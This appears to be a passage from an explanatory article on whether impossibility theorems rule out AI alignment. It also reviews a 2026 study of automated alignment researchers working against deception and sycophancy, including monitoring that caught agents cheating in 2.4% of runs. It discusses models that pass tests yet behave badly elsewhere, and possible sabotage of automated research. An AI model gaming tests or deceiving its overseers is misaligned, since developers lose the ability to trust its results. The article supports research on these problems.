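The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers need to check only the programs they build, which they can design to be easy to check. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable, and researchers have formally verified an operating system. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER also saw no need for an advanced AI system to run arbitrary programs. It acknowledged that complex systems may still be very hard to predict in practice.

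Programming languages can also be designed this way. *Do Expressive Programming Languages Always Have Undefined Behavior?* discusses operations such as dividing by zero, whose result a language may leave undefined. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a property that every program has, so a designer can avoid the theorem by creating a language in which no program can do anything undefined.

Rice's theorem meets the first three requirements when the strategy is to build a universal checker. It doesn't apply to training with human ratings, because that doesn't involve checking every possible program. It also gives no reason to think that models trained this way resemble the programs in its proof.

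### Machines that halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems that always stop after a limited number of steps. It assumes a judge function that takes an input and an output and returns whether the output is acceptable. If the inputs to such a system have a fixed length, one can run it on every input and apply the judge to each result. This takes far too long in practice, since there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs of 100 characters at 8 bits each. Applying the judge to each output as the system is used, and replacing any rejected output with a harmless one, takes less computation.

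This guarantees that every output satisfies the judge, but in the hard case people lack a good judge. If the judge is a model trained on human ratings, the filter lets through whatever people would approve of, including what they would approve by mistake. Melo and his co-authors say the main difficulty is defining the judge, and in an earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), they wrote that making alignment decidable does not solve alignment.

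Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objected that halting helps only with one fixed system at a time. A single finite system can be checked in principle, though this may take an impractical amount of computation, but checking a claim about all finite systems is undecidable. He also proved that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can always determine whether a self-modifying system will stay safe after its next change.

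Self-modification makes the argument more relevant, because a system might turn itself into a program that nobody chose. But a checker doesn't have to judge every change correctly. It could accept only changes that come with a proof of safety. It would then reject some safe changes, though it would never accept an unsafe one as long as the definition of safety was correct. Gumbau Mezquita counts this kind of restriction as a sacrifice of generality, speed or exactness, and he agrees that his theorem doesn't show that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

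### Arguments that prove too much

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed dozens of results and sorted them into five kinds: limits on deduction, on learning from finite experience, on telling apart things that produce the same data, on meeting several goals at once, and on available resources. They place Rice's theorem among the limits on deduction, which rule out 100% guarantees but not probabilistic ones. They also found that some theorems are too specific or rely on unstated assumptions. Yampolskiy's own proof that people can't fully control AI applies equally to controlling another person, or oneself, so it reveals little about what is special about AI.

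Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about inferring values and most of the theorems about human ratings belong with those showing that different things can produce the same data. Theorems of this kind are the closest to countermodels in mathematics.

Some later papers claim much more. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) uses a diagonal argument to prove that for any list of alignment techniques, some policy exists that none of them aligns. The proof gives no reason to expect anyone to build that policy, and developers can choose which models to start from. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) claims to "eliminate entire classes of proposed solutions", including debate and interpretability research. A universal approximator is a type of system, such as a neural network, that can approximate any function in a very broad class as closely as desired. Some of those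 functions would be catastrophic, but this doesn't show that training will find one. The same reasoning would seem to rule out using a neural network to read handwritten digits.

### Whether current research reaches the hard case

In July 2022 Soares, who had helped to pose the shutdown problem, reviewed research plans in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He argued that they neglect what he calls the sharp left turn, the point at which a system becomes generally capable and its abilities carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. *Wonder about the hard parts of the alignment problem* illustrates this with evolution, which gave humans a sex drive that spread genes very well until people became capable enough to invent contraception. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares added that working out how to aim such a system looks harder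 than deciding where to aim it.

If he is right, success with today's models could be misleading, because the failure would appear only later. But his argument is not a barrier result, because it doesn't define a family of plans exactly, and evolution is only one example. Unlike evolution, developers can also look for differences between what they want and what a model does, although they can correct only the ones they recognize.

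*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* accepts that current techniques depend on human supervision, and that people won't be able to supervise superhuman models reliably. It still describes alignment as a solvable machine learning problem that researchers can study scientifically as models improve. The dispute continues, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), a position paper from November, questions the assumptions behind alignment research more generally.

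### The automated researchers of August 2026

The best recent evidence for iteration is Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers and gave them ten failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying each on a small open model for about 30 minutes, and sharing their results.

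A method's score was the fraction of the gap to perfect performance that it closed. For example, a method that raised a model's performance on a test from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap. Each method had to improve performance on three to five tests at once, and it scored zero if performance on any test failed to improve. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities. They also monitored the agents for cheating and found it in 2.4% of runs. None of the reported methods came from those runs.

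For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced the failures in most of the longer simulated conversations. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%. This comparison favors the agents, because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts.

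In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. It raised the model's alignment score to 65% with about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

These results bear on the fourth requirement. A countermodel for a set of tests is a model that passes them and still behaves badly elsewhere. In this study, improvements on several tests usually carried over to new ones, so training did not typically produce such a model. But gains from optimizing for a single test did not carry over. Whether a countermodel is realistic may therefore depend on how varied the tests are.

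Chen and colleagues chose these failures because people already had ways to measure them. They write that their results may not extend to tasks that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge. TechCrunch, in *An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI* (2026), gave the paper's original title as "Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures". The later title limits the claim to well-characterized failures.

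*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why the difference matters. Even if no AI system sabotages automated alignment research, the results could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then trust a model they had failed to align. More automated research of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help, because the errors would also affect how people judge its results.

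Some experiments come closer. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes agents that outperformed human researchers at working out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weaker model stands in for people who can't judge the stronger one, while the experimenters can still score the outcome on questions whose answers they know. Such experiments could show how often training produces a model that satisfies a weak supervisor and is still wrong, and whether this happens more often as the gap in ability grows. That would be evidence about the fourth requirement, although someone would still have to argue that the trend continues once nobody knows the answers.
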